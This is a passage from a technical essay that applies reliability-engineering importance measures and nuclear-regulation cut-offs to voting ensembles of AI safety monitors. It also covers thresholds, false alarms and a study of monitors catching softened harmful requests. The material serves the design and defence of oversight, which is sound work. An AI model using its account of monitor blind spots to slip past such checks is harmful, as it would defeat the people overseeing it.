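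A 1975 result by L. Gleser uses the sum of the reliabilities instead. Spreading never lowers h if the sum is at least k + 1, and never raises it if the sum is at most k − 2. Boland and Proschan note that neither result implies the other. The monitors in the running example all meet the threshold of one half, but their sum is 2.4 and Gleser's condition requires 3. In a 2-of-5 vote with one monitor at 0.2 and four at 0.95, the sum of 4 satisfies Gleser's condition, but the weak monitor is below the threshold of 0.25.

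Neither condition settles the covariance order, which depends on the odds of the two monitors as well as on b/a.

### Hellmich's 2-of-3 table, recalculated

Hellmich illustrates the disagreement with four sets of reliabilities in a 2-of-3 vote, but the 2016 preprint contains two mistakes. The table's caption labels the orderings as descending in importance, but they are ascending. The text also wrongly gives the most reliable component the highest Birnbaum importance when all three reliabilities are at most one half, and the lowest when all are at least one half. The paper's own formulas, and the theorem by Boland and Proschan that it cites, give the opposite result. The corrected values follow, with each ordering from most to least important.

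| p_1, p_2, p_3 | Birnbaum importance of 1, 2, 3 | Birnbaum order | Covariance importance of 1, 2, 3 | Covariance order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.26 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.0342, 0.0544, 0.0546 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.46 | 1 and 2 tied, 3 | 0.105, 0.120, 0.115 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.46, 0.50, 0.50 | 2 and 3 tied, 1 | 0.115, 0.120, 0.105 | 2, 1, 3 |
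| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.26, 0.34, 0.38 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.0546, 0.0544, 0.0342 | 1, 2, 3 |

The preprint's table does not show the two ties. Each occurs because the monitor outside the tied pair detects exactly half of all dangerous events, which makes a and b equal.

Hellmich's conclusion that covariance importance tends to order components the opposite way from Birnbaum importance still holds after the corrections. Of the twelve pairs of monitors in the four rows, the two measures rank eight in opposite orders and two in the same order, and Birnbaum importance ties the other two. Hellmich revised the paper after comments from referees, and the later version appeared in *Mathematical Methods of Operations Research*. Readers of that version may want to compare its table with the values above.

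The first and last rows contain the same numbers in reverse, as do the two middle rows. Exchanging flags and misses turns a k-of-n vote into an (n − k + 1)-of-n vote, so a 2-of-3 vote turns into itself. Replacing every monitor's detection reliability with its miss rate therefore leaves each monitor's importance unchanged.

### A 3-of-5 vote

With more monitors, the covariance order may not be close to either the order of reliability or its reverse. For example, if five monitors detect 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of dangerous events and the system needs three flags, its reliability is 0.946.

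| p_i | p_i·q_i | Birnbaum importance | Covariance importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.107 | 0.0258 |
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.132 | 0.0278 |
| 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.169 | 0.0271 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.201 | 0.0181 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.214 | 0.0102 |

All five monitors are above the threshold of one half, so Birnbaum importance rises with reliability. A result from Darroch (1964) also gives a quick check. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* proves that this distribution is bell-shaped, with its peak at a whole number next to the mean. If the detection reliabilities of the remaining monitors add up to at least k − 1, the distribution is still rising between k − 2 and k − 1, so b is at least a. Here the remaining three always add up to at least 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1, which is more than k − 1 = 2.

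Covariance importance ranks the 0.7 monitor first, then the 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95 monitors. The weakest monitor has the largest variance but is pivotal least often. The 0.7 monitor's Birnbaum importance is 23% higher than the 0.6 monitor's and its variance is only 12.5% lower, so the product of the two, which is covariance importance, is higher. The 0.8 monitor's Birnbaum importance is 28% higher than the 0.7 monitor's, but its variance is 24% lower, so the product is slightly lower.

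The pairwise condition gives the same result. For the 0.6 and 0.7 monitors, the remaining three raise exactly one flag with probability a = 0.032 and exactly two with probability b = 0.283. The ratio b/a is 8.8, above the product of the pair's odds, 3.5, so both measures rank the 0.7 monitor higher. For the 0.7 and 0.8 monitors, b/a is 7.2 and the product is 9.3, so covariance importance ranks the 0.7 monitor higher, while Birnbaum importance ranks the 0.8 monitor higher. The measures agree on only two of the ten pairs, 0.6 against 0.7 and 0.6 against 0.8.

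For the same five monitors, the two importance measures disagree on the ranking at some values of k and agree at others. Monitors are labeled by detection reliability and listed from most to least important.

| k | Threshold (k − 1)/(n − 1) | Birnbaum order | Covariance order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.95 |
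| 3 | 0.5 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.95, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |

For any pair, b/a falls as k rises. Both measures rank the more reliable monitor first at k = 1 and the less reliable one first at k = n. Birnbaum importance reverses this order when b/a drops below 1. For reliable monitors, covariance importance reverses it earlier, when b/a drops below the product of the two monitors' odds. At any value of k between the two reversals, the measures rank the pair in opposite orders.

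In the row for k = 4, the monitors fall on both sides of the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply to the vote as a whole, and the Birnbaum order follows no simple pattern. Individual pairs may still be easy to rank. The 0.6 and 0.7 monitors are both below 0.75, but the other three are all above it, so the 0.7 monitor ranks higher by Boland and Proschan's lemma.

### How improvement can demote a monitor

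Suppose a team retrains monitor 1 of the running example and leaves the other two unchanged. Monitor 1's Birnbaum importance stays at 0.26, but its rank changes on both measures.

| p_1 | h | Birnbaum order | Covariance importance of 1, 2, 3 | Covariance order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.889 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.0592, 0.0608, 0.0369 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 0.70 | 0.902 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.0546, 0.0544, 0.0342 | 1, 2, 3 |
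| 0.85 | 0.941 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.0332, 0.0352, 0.0261 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.967 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.0124, 0.0224, 0.0207 | 2, 3, 1 |

Raising monitor 1's reliability from 0.70 to 0.85 lifts system reliability from 0.902 to 0.941 and cuts the vote's misses by 40%. Monitor 1 drops from first to second in covariance importance. It rises from last to second in Birnbaum importance because the other two monitors are now pivotal less often. At a reliability of 0.95, it ranks first in Birnbaum importance and last in covariance importance.

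Monitor 1 ranks first in covariance importance only while its detection reliability is between about 0.692 and 0.8. Below 0.692, Birnbaum and covariance importance are both higher for monitor 2, the more reliable of the two. Improving monitor 1's reliability from 0.65 to 0.70 therefore moves it from second place to first in the covariance ranking. Its covariance importance falls, but monitor 2's falls faster. Above 0.692, covariance importance is higher for the less reliable of the two, so monitor 1 drops below monitor 2 once its reliability exceeds monitor 2's, at 0.8.

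Nuclear engineers have also found that improving a part can change its rank in misleading ways. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä of the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK analyze a series of improvements to a simple pumping system, in which two branches, each with a pump and a valve, feed a single pipe. They first rank the parts on two widely used measures. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the system's failure probability that comes from combinations of failures involving the part. The risk increase factor is how many times more likely the system is to fail if the part has already failed.

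Making the second pump ten times more reliable cut the system's failure probability from 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.02 × 10⁻⁶. With cut-offs of 0.1 for Fussell-Vesely importance and 1,000 for the risk increase factor, this would have moved the pump from the medium-risk to the high-risk group. It would also have moved the valve in the same branch from low risk to high risk, although the valve itself was unchanged. Both measures divide by the system's total failure probability, so a part can look more important simply because the total has shrunk.

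Covariance importance involves no such division. A monitor's rank under it changes because of the variance factor, and in the running example improving the monitor lowers its rank. Laitonen and Niemelä recommend plotting Birnbaum importance against failure probability, which also suits monitors. An improved monitor moves sideways on this plot, and the others move only if their own Birnbaum importance has changed. Lines on the plot join parts with the same product of failure probability and Birnbaum importance. Covariance importance is that product multiplied by p_i. The extra factor hardly matters for a pump that fails once in a thousand demands, but it does matter for a monitor that misses 30% of dangerous events.

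The order of the gains also depends on the kind of improvement. *The increase of reliability of k-out-of-n systems through improving a component* (1989) treats these gains as a natural measure of importance and finds that the rankings may differ considerably between kinds of improvement. Raising each monitor's reliability in turn by the same small number of percentage points produces gains in Birnbaum order, while giving each monitor in turn an equally reliable backup produces gains in covariance order. If a monitor and its backup count as one voter that flags whenever either does, the pair's detection reliability is 1 − q_i², which is p_i·q_i higher than the monitor's alone. The gain in h is then p_i·q_i·I^B(i), which is the covariance importance. A backup for monitor 1 would raise its reliability from 0.70 to 0.91 and add 0.0546 to h, while a backup for monitor 3 would raise its reliability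 from 0.90 to 0.99 and add 0.0342.

A similar reversal occurs in an economic model of teams that vote on yes-or-no questions. *Investment in human capital in team members* finds that more competent members contribute more to the chance of a correct decision. But under certain conditions on how training improves competence, the best policy is to train the least competent member first.

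## Which measure answers which question

A team with several monitors has to decide things like which one to retrain, which outage to treat as an emergency, or which one to drop. Birnbaum and covariance importance answer only some of these questions directly. This table matches each question to a number for the running example, where the vote needs two flags and h = 0.902.

| Question about monitor i | Measure | Monitor 1 (0.7) | Monitor 2 (0.8) | Monitor 3 (0.9) | Order |
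|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much would h fall if it went silent? | Risk achievement, p_i·I^B(i) | 0.182 | 0.272 | 0.342 | 3, 2, 1 |
| How much would h rise if it never missed? | Risk reduction, q_i·I^B(i) | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 1, 2, 3 |
| How fast does h rise with p_i? | Birnbaum importance, I^B(i) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 3, 2, 1 |
| How strongly do its misses go with the vote's misses? | Covariance importance, p_i·q_i·I^B(i) | 0.0546 | 0.0544 | 0.0342 | 1, 2, 3 |
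| How much of h is to its credit? | Shapley value | 0.259 | 0.304 | 0.339 | 3, 2, 1 |

### Losing a monitor and perfecting one

Suppose monitor 3 crashes and the software around it returns "safe" for every event. The vote needs two flags, so monitors 1 and 2 must both flag an event, and h falls from 0.902 to 0.56. Out of 1,000 dangerous events, 342 more get through. The same crash in monitor 1 lets through 182 more. Risk achievement is therefore the right measure for deciding which monitor most needs a spare server or an engineer on call.

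Risk reduction is the most that improving a monitor can add to h. Rausand calls it the improvement potential in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides that accompanies a textbook on system reliability. Perfecting monitor 3 would add 0.038 to h, while raising monitor 1 from 0.70 to 0.85 would add 0.039. Halving the weakest monitor's misses therefore helps slightly more than eliminating the strongest monitor's, even though monitor 3 has the highest Birnbaum importance.

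Since no real component is perfect, Rausand also defines a credible improvement potential, the gain from replacing a component with the best one available. If the best available monitor detected 95% of dangerous events, replacing monitor 1, 2 or 3 with it would raise system reliability by 0.065, 0.051 or 0.019, respectively.

When monitors miss independently, they can be ranked by either measure without calculating it. As in the pairwise comparison of the two importance measures, let a and b be the probabilities that exactly k − 2 and exactly k − 1 of the monitors other than i and j flag. Monitor i's risk achievement exceeds monitor j's by (p_i − p_j)·b, and its risk reduction exceeds j's by (p_j − p_i)·a. Since a and b are never negative, risk achievement never ranks the less reliable monitor higher, and risk reduction never ranks the more reliable one higher. All monitors tie on risk achievement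 if every monitor must flag, because losing any of them reduces h to zero, and they tie on risk reduction if one flag is enough, because perfecting any of them raises h to 1.

The sizes still matter. They show, for example, that losing monitor 3 would cost nine times as much detection as perfecting it would add.

### Small improvements and their cost

For a small improvement, Birnbaum importance gives the gain in h per unit of detection reliability, but a unit may cost more for one monitor than for another. In 1968 Birnbaum proposed dividing each component's importance by its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of reliability at its present level, and spending on the component with the highest ratio. Splitting a small budget never does better, because the gain per dollar from a mixture is a weighted average of the separate ratios.

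Suppose one more percentage point of detection costs $10,000 for monitor 1, $15,000 for monitor 2 and $40,000 for monitor 3. A point adds 0.0026, 0.0034 and 0.0038 to h, respectively, so $10,000 adds 0.0026, 0.0023 and 0.0010, and monitor 1 gives the largest gain per dollar. Monitor 3 would beat monitor 1 only if a point on monitor 3 cost less than 1.46 times as much as a point on monitor 1, where 1.46 is the ratio of their Birnbaum importances. Costs and importances change as monitors improve, so the team has to repeat the calculation after each round of spending.

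Birnbaum expected marginal cost to increase with reliability, and without limit as a component approached perfection. The way it increases can determine the ranking:

- If a point costs the same for every monitor, the rule gives the Birnbaum order.
- If halving the miss rate costs the same for every monitor, a point costs more as the miss rate falls, in proportion to 1/q_i. The rule then gives the risk reduction order, and halving the misses of monitors 1, 2 and 3 adds 0.039, 0.034 and 0.019.
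- If multiplying a monitor's odds of detection by a given factor always costs the same, the rule gives the covariance order. Raising the odds by 10% adds about 0.0051, 0.0050 and 0.0031.

Birnbaum importance also helps plan measurements. Rausand suggests starting with rough reliability estimates, then putting most of the effort into better data for the components with high Birnbaum importance. An error of two percentage points in p_3 shifts the estimate of h by 0.0076, compared with 0.0052 for the same error in p_1.

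### Contribution to preventing catastrophe

When people ask which monitor matters most, they often mean which one contributes most to preventing catastrophe. The natural way to measure this is to count the catastrophes that would have happened without each monitor. Out of 1,000 dangerous events, the vote stops 902. All three monitors flag 504 of these, so the vote would still have stopped them if any one monitor had been missing. Exactly two monitors flag the other 398, and each of those events would have got through without either flag. Monitor 1 supplied a necessary flag for 182 events, monitor 2 for 272 and monitor 3 for 342. These counts are the monitors' risk achievement, and monitor 3 ranks first.

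Covariance importance ranks monitor 3 last because it multiplies risk achievement by the miss rate. As Hellmich notes, if two components have the same risk achievement, the less reliable one has the higher covariance importance. That makes little sense for a measure of contribution, because a perfect monitor 3 would have a covariance importance of zero even though its risk achievement would be 0.38, the highest possible with these two partners.

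Birnbaum importance ranks the monitors in the same order as risk achievement here, but it counts every event on which a monitor's verdict is decisive, including those the monitor misses and could be improved to catch. The orders differ in a 3-of-3 vote, where Birnbaum importance ranks monitor 1 first but risk achievement is 0.504 for every monitor.

### What covariance importance is good for

The best argument for covariance importance is that it shows where the present failures are concentrated. Of 1,000 dangerous events, 98 get through. Monitor 1 misses 84 of those, monitor 2 misses 74 and monitor 3 misses 44. Monitor 1 misses 30% of all dangerous events, so it would miss about 29 of the 98 even if its verdict had nothing to do with the outcome. The excess is about 55. For monitor 2 the excess is 74 − 20 = 54, and for monitor 3 it is 44 − 10 = 34. Dividing these excesses by 1,000 gives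 the covariance importances. An investigator of the present failures therefore has good reason to look at monitors 1 and 2 first.

The argument is weaker if the investigator wants to know how dangerous each miss is. The vote misses 28% of the events that monitor 1 misses, 37% of those that monitor 2 misses, and 44% of those that monitor 3 misses. Monitor 1 has high covariance importance because it misses so often.

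Association can also be measured by the correlation coefficient, which is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the monitor's verdict and the outcome. It is 0.40 for monitor 1, 0.46 for monitor 2 and 0.38 for monitor 3. Monitor 2 therefore ranks first by correlation, as it does by mutual information, but not by covariance. On all three measures, monitor 3's misses have the weakest association with the vote's misses.

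Risk reduction is easier to interpret when deciding what to repair, because it directly shows how many events a repair would stop. Fixing monitor 1, for example, would stop 78 of the 98 events. Covariance importance multiplies risk reduction by p_i, so the two measures differ by at most 5% for monitors that detect at least 95% of events. In a few cases covariance importance is exactly the quantity needed, such as the gain from giving a monitor an equally reliable, independent backup. It is useful for diagnosing weakness, but a team should not use it to decide which monitor to remove.

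### Removing a monitor and choosing k again

Risk achievement assumes that the vote still needs k flags after a monitor stops flagging. A team that deliberately removes a monitor must choose a new voting rule for the rest. If two monitors remain, the team can require flags from both or from only one.

| Monitor removed | h if both others must flag | h if one flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None (2-of-3 vote) | 0.902 | 0.902 |
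| 1 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

If one flag is enough, removing any monitor, even the best one, increases detection. The gains of 0.078, 0.068 and 0.038 equal the risk reductions because removing a monitor and lowering k by one has the same effect as replacing the monitor with one that flags everything. Such a monitor never misses a dangerous event, but it also flags every harmless one, so false alarms increase.

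The same holds for any k-of-n vote where k is at least 2. After monitor i is removed, keeping k gives h(0_i), which is never higher than the original h, and lowering k by one gives h(1_i), which is never lower. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, h is 0.946. Removing the weakest monitor changes it to 0.882 if three flags are still required, or 0.989 if only two are. The monitor will look indispensable if a team quotes only the 0.882, and harmful if it quotes only the 0.989.

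On detection alone, dropping monitor 1 is best under either rule, because the two most reliable monitors make the best pair. False alarms and running costs could change that choice.

Crashes raise the same issue. If the software treats an error as "safe", both remaining monitors must flag. If it treats an error as a flag, only one of them needs to. The developers should choose between these before a crash happens.

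### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members, divides all of the system reliability h among the monitors. Risk achievement does not. Its three values add up to 0.796 because it counts each event with exactly two flags twice and ignores events that all three monitors flag.

To calculate it, imagine switching on the monitors one at a time and credit each with the rise in h when it joins. Then average over all possible orders. For monitor 1 there are six orders:

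1. In two of them monitor 1 comes first and adds nothing, since one monitor cannot supply two flags.
2. If it joins after monitor 2 alone, it adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it joins after monitor 3 alone, it adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
3. In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds its risk achievement, 0.182.

Monitor 1's average is (0 + 0 + 0.56 + 0.63 + 0.182 + 0.182)/6 = 0.259. The averages for monitors 2 and 3 are 0.304 and 0.339, and the three values add up to 0.902.

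In a k-of-n vote, a team can compute the Shapley value simply by splitting the credit for each stopped event equally among the monitors that flagged it. Monitor 1 gets a third of the credit for the 504 events that all three monitors flag and half for the 182 that it and exactly one other monitor flag, for a total of 168 + 91 = 259 per 1,000. The team can count these events from a log of dangerous events, even if the monitors' misses are not independent.

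The calculation assumes that every order of adding the monitors is equally likely and that the vote needs two flags however many monitors are running. The second assumption is artificial, because a team with one monitor would act on its flag alone. If the vote instead needed a strict majority of the running monitors, it would take one flag with one monitor and two flags with two. The Shapley values would be 0.209, 0.304 and 0.389. The ranking would stay the same, but monitor 1's value would fall by about a fifth.

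With independent misses and a fixed k, the Shapley value never ranks a less reliable monitor above a more reliable one. It is suited to reporting how much each monitor contributed or to sharing costs among teams. It does not predict the effect of a decision. Monitor 1's share is 0.259, but losing it would cause a drop of 0.182.

### Cut-offs in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators use importance measures to decide which parts of a plant need special treatment, meaning requirements beyond normal industrial practice. They rely mainly on the two ratios from the Finnish pump study. One is the risk increase factor, which US guidance calls risk achievement worth. Losing monitor 1 would raise the vote's miss probability from 0.098 to 0.28, so its risk achievement worth is the ratio of the two, 2.86.

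The other ratio is Fussell-Vesely importance, which in a k-of-n vote is the share of the vote's misses that monitor i also missed. For monitor 1 it is 84/98, or 0.86. Criticality importance, also called fractional contribution, is risk reduction divided by the vote's miss probability, 1 − h, which for monitor 1 is 78/98, or 0.80.

Analysts often use the names "Fussell-Vesely importance" and "fractional contribution" interchangeably. In *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) use a 2-of-3 system to show why their values differ. Fussell-Vesely importance includes cases in which all three components fail, although repairing one of them would not save the system. In the running example, those are the 6 events in 1,000 that all the monitors miss. Bäckström and colleagues recommend fractional contribution for setting priorities because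 it is exactly the fraction by which the system's failure probability rises when a component's failure probability doubles. Doubling monitor 1's miss rate to 0.6 would raise the vote's misses from 98 to 176 per 1,000, an increase of 80%.

The US cut-offs come from a 2005 guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, or NEI, the industry's trade association. A part is a candidate for the safety-significant group if it exceeds any one of three values:

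- A total Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, summed over all the ways the part can fail.
- A risk achievement worth above 2 for any single failure of the part.
- A risk achievement worth above 20 for a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together.

In the guideline's example, a valve has a risk achievement worth of 1.7 for its own failures, which is below the cut-off. The valve still qualifies on two other grounds, because its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.0108 and a common-cause failure of the valve and two others has a risk achievement worth of 54.

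Even if a part falls below all three cut-offs, analysts must repeat the calculation with higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure, and a panel then reviews the result. If the part ends up in the low-significance group, the regulation relaxes only the special requirements and does not let the owner remove safety-related equipment from the plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted this method for trial use in Regulatory Guide 1.201 in May 2006, while allowing plant owners to propose others. The NRC still lists that version. It reviewed the guide in June 2025 and identified issues for future consideration, but did not replace it. A broader revision of the reactor rules is under way, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) indicates that new draft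 guidance still relies on the panel process in Regulatory Guide 1.201. The final rule was due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### Could the same cut-offs work for monitors?

Applied to the three monitors, the cut-offs put everything in the same group.

| Measure | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Cut-off |
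|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | 2.86 | 3.78 | 4.49 | 2 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The Fussell-Vesely cut-off of 0.005 suits a plant model with many parts, most of which contribute to only a tiny share of possible accidents. In a vote among three monitors, each monitor contributes to a large share of the failures. Monitor 1 would fall below the cut-off only if it missed fewer than about one dangerous event in 2,800, with the other two unchanged.

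The common-cause cut-off of 20 fails in the opposite direction. If all three monitors missed every dangerous event, the vote's miss probability would rise from 0.098 to 1. This is a ratio of 10.2, the highest possible for this vote, so the cut-off would not flag even the complete loss of monitoring. Much larger ratios are possible in a reactor because core damage is normally very rare.

Ratios also make it hard to compare voting rules. Losing monitor 3 lowers h by 0.342 in the 2-of-3 vote, but would lower it by only 0.054 if one flag were enough. Its risk achievement worth would nevertheless rise from 4.49 to 10, because the vote's ordinary miss probability would fall to 0.006. Within a single vote, the ratios all have the same miss probability as their denominator, so the problem affects the cut-offs but not the rankings.

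Limits on absolute changes would carry over better. For changes to existing plants, the NRC's proposed rule would require any increase in core damage frequency to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year and the total to stay below 10⁻⁴, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes. The counterpart for monitors is the expected number of dangerous events missed per year. If a system faces 50 dangerous events a year, the 2-of-3 vote misses about 5. Losing monitor 1 would add about 9 misses, and losing monitor 3 would add about 17. To set a limit on that scale, a developer would need an estimate of how often dangerous events occur and a judgment of how much harm each one does, which a test of detection reliability doesn't provide.

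## Thresholds, false alarms and graded scores

Many monitors return a score, such as an estimated probability that an event is dangerous, and the surrounding software flags the event if the score passes a threshold. Such a monitor has no detection reliability p_i until someone chooses the threshold. Loosening the threshold flags more dangerous events but also more harmless ones, so it raises both p_i and the false alarm rate f_i, the probability that monitor i flags a harmless event. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares missed detections and false alarms to the two kinds of error in a statistical test. The working-or-failed model covers only missed detections and takes the threshold as given.

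### How the threshold changes the ranking

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on harmful requests to the model Gemma-4-31B-IT. Each of 647 requests came in three versions, from indirect to blunt. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one, so only a monitor could have stopped the softer version. Karne set every monitor's threshold to flag the same share of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, and repeated the test for shares from 0.1% to 10%.

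The ranking of the monitors changed as the false alarm rate rose. At a rate of 0.1%, the text classifier Qwen3Guard caught none of the 344 requests and ranked last. At 10%, it caught 75% and ranked second. Latent Guard, which reads the model's internal activations, fell from second to sixth over the same range.

Suppose a developer puts these two monitors in a 2-of-3 vote with WildGuard, another text classifier. If they missed independently, Karne's detection rates would give these importances:

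| Monitor | p_i at f_i = 1% | Birnbaum | Covariance | p_i at f_i = 10% | Birnbaum | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.49 | 0.390 | 0.097 | 0.89 | 0.497 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.29 | 0.492 | 0.101 | 0.75 | 0.496 | 0.092 |
| Latent Guard | 0.24 | 0.494 | 0.090 | 0.51 | 0.304 | 0.076 |

At the 1% setting, all three monitors catch less than half of the requests, so Birnbaum importance ranks the least reliable one first. At 10%, they all catch more than half, so the Birnbaum order reverses. WildGuard also drops from second to last in covariance importance. A monitor's rank therefore depends partly on the thresholds chosen, and it means little unless the thresholds of every monitor in the vote are known.

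False alarm rates also depend on the traffic. The thresholds that flagged 1% of Karne's harmless prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another collection of real conversations.

Many developers use a threshold of 0.5 by default, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, performed best near 0.1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each classifier. One maximizes the Youden index, which amounts to maximizing p_i − f_i. The other equals the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so the classifier misses none of them. On those examples, p_i is 1 and covariance importance is zero, however many harmless events the classifier flags.

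A threshold can also be too fine for the scores' numerical precision. One of Karne's monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard, gave so many scores close to 1 that its 1% threshold lay within 10⁻⁸ of 1. Numerical noise determined some of its verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of them changed from one run to the next. Other monitors have no adjustable threshold because they return only a word such as "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from such a model by reading the probability of the first token of its answer.

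### False alarms in the running example

Suppose the three monitors in the running example have false alarm rates f_i of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. If their false alarms are independent, replacing p_i with f_i in the formula for h gives g, the probability that the vote stops a harmless event. The last column assumes that one event in 1,000 is dangerous.

| k | Detection, h | System false alarm rate, g | Share of stopped events that are dangerous |
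|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.0783 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.902 | 0.00168 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.00001 | 98% |

The two-flag rule has a false alarm rate of 0.17%, compared with 5% for monitor 3 alone. Requiring one flag instead of two would detect 92 more of every 1,000 dangerous events but would produce 47 times as many false alarms.

A fixed limit on false alarms may fall between the rates for two values of k. With a limit of 1%, for example, k = 1 exceeds the limit and k = 2 uses less than half of it. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) treats the k-of-n vote as a special case of rules in which the number of flags sets the probability of stopping an event. Stopping every event with two or more flags, and a random 10.9% of those with one flag, would use the full 1% and raise detection from 0.902 to 0.912.

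The same substitution gives the importance measures on harmless events.

| Monitor | Birnbaum, dangerous events | Birnbaum, harmless events | Covariance, dangerous events | Covariance, harmless events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.068 | 0.0546 | 0.00067 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.059 | 0.0544 | 0.00116 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.0342 | 0.00141 |

Both rankings of the monitors reverse between dangerous and harmless events. Boland and Proschan's threshold of one half explains the Birnbaum reversal, since every p_i is above it and every f_i is below it. For harmless events, covariance importance is Birnbaum importance multiplied by f_i(1 − f_i), which is almost five times as large for monitor 3 as for monitor 1. Monitor 3's false alarms therefore have the strongest association with the vote's false alarms, even though its misses have the weakest association with the vote's misses.

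### Putting a price on both errors

To combine the two rankings, a team needs the cost of a miss, C_M, the cost of a false alarm, C_F, and the share of events that are dangerous, π. The expected cost per event is

π·C_M·(1 − h) + (1 − π)·C_F·g.

Dividing by π·C_M leaves (1 − h) + r·g, where

r = (1 − π)·C_F / (π·C_M).

The number r is how many percentage points of detection are worth giving up to avoid one percentage point of false alarms.

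Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used an exchange rate of 10 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on the false alarm rate for ordinary requests and 5 on the miss rate. At its threshold, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would make a miss count about 100 times as much as a false alarm.

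With r = 10, the loss (1 − h) + r·g in the running example is 0.789 for k = 1, 0.115 for k = 2 and 0.496 for k = 3. The two-flag rule has the lowest loss for any r between 1.2 and 238. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous, this range corresponds to a miss being between about 4 and 832 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss would be a catastrophe and a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, one flag should be enough to raise an alarm.

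How the two importances combine depends on the decision. These are the results for three decisions with r = 10:

| Monitor | Detection needed per point of false alarms to justify a looser threshold | Net gain from a backup | Weighted association with the vote's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 points | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 0.020 | 0.048 |

The first column of results covers a small change of threshold. Loosening monitor i's threshold raises h by the monitor's Birnbaum importance on dangerous events times the rise in p_i, and raises g by its Birnbaum importance on harmless events times the rise in f_i. The change is worthwhile if the ratio of the rise in p_i to the rise in f_i is more than r times the ratio of the monitor's importance on harmless events to its importance on dangerous events. Monitor 3 is the best candidate for a looser threshold.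 Its flag is often decisive on dangerous events, and it is seldom decisive on harmless events because monitors 1 and 2 rarely raise false alarms.

The best threshold for one monitor depends on the thresholds of the others, so a team cannot tune each one separately. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes the same problem for radar and other sensors. The best thresholds must satisfy a set of linked equations, but a solution to those equations may not be the best one overall. Even identical sensors sometimes do better with different thresholds, although using the same threshold for all of them often works nearly as well.

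Giving a monitor an equally good, independent backup raises h by the monitor's covariance importance on dangerous events and g by its covariance importance on harmless events. The net gain is the first increase minus r times the second. Even if it costs nothing to run, a backup for monitor 3 is worth having only while r is below 24. The limits for monitors 1 and 2 are 81 and 47.

An investigator who wants to know which monitor's errors covary most with the vote's errors should instead add the two covariance importances, after multiplying the one for harmless events by r. Monitor 2 ranks first on this sum, although it ranks second on each kind of event separately.

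### The best way to combine verdicts

A plain count gives every flag the same weight. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining the yes-or-no verdicts of independent detectors. It follows from the costs above in three steps:

1. Take one pattern of flags and passes. Letting such events through costs π·C_M times the pattern's probability on dangerous events. Stopping them costs (1 − π)·C_F times its probability on harmless events.
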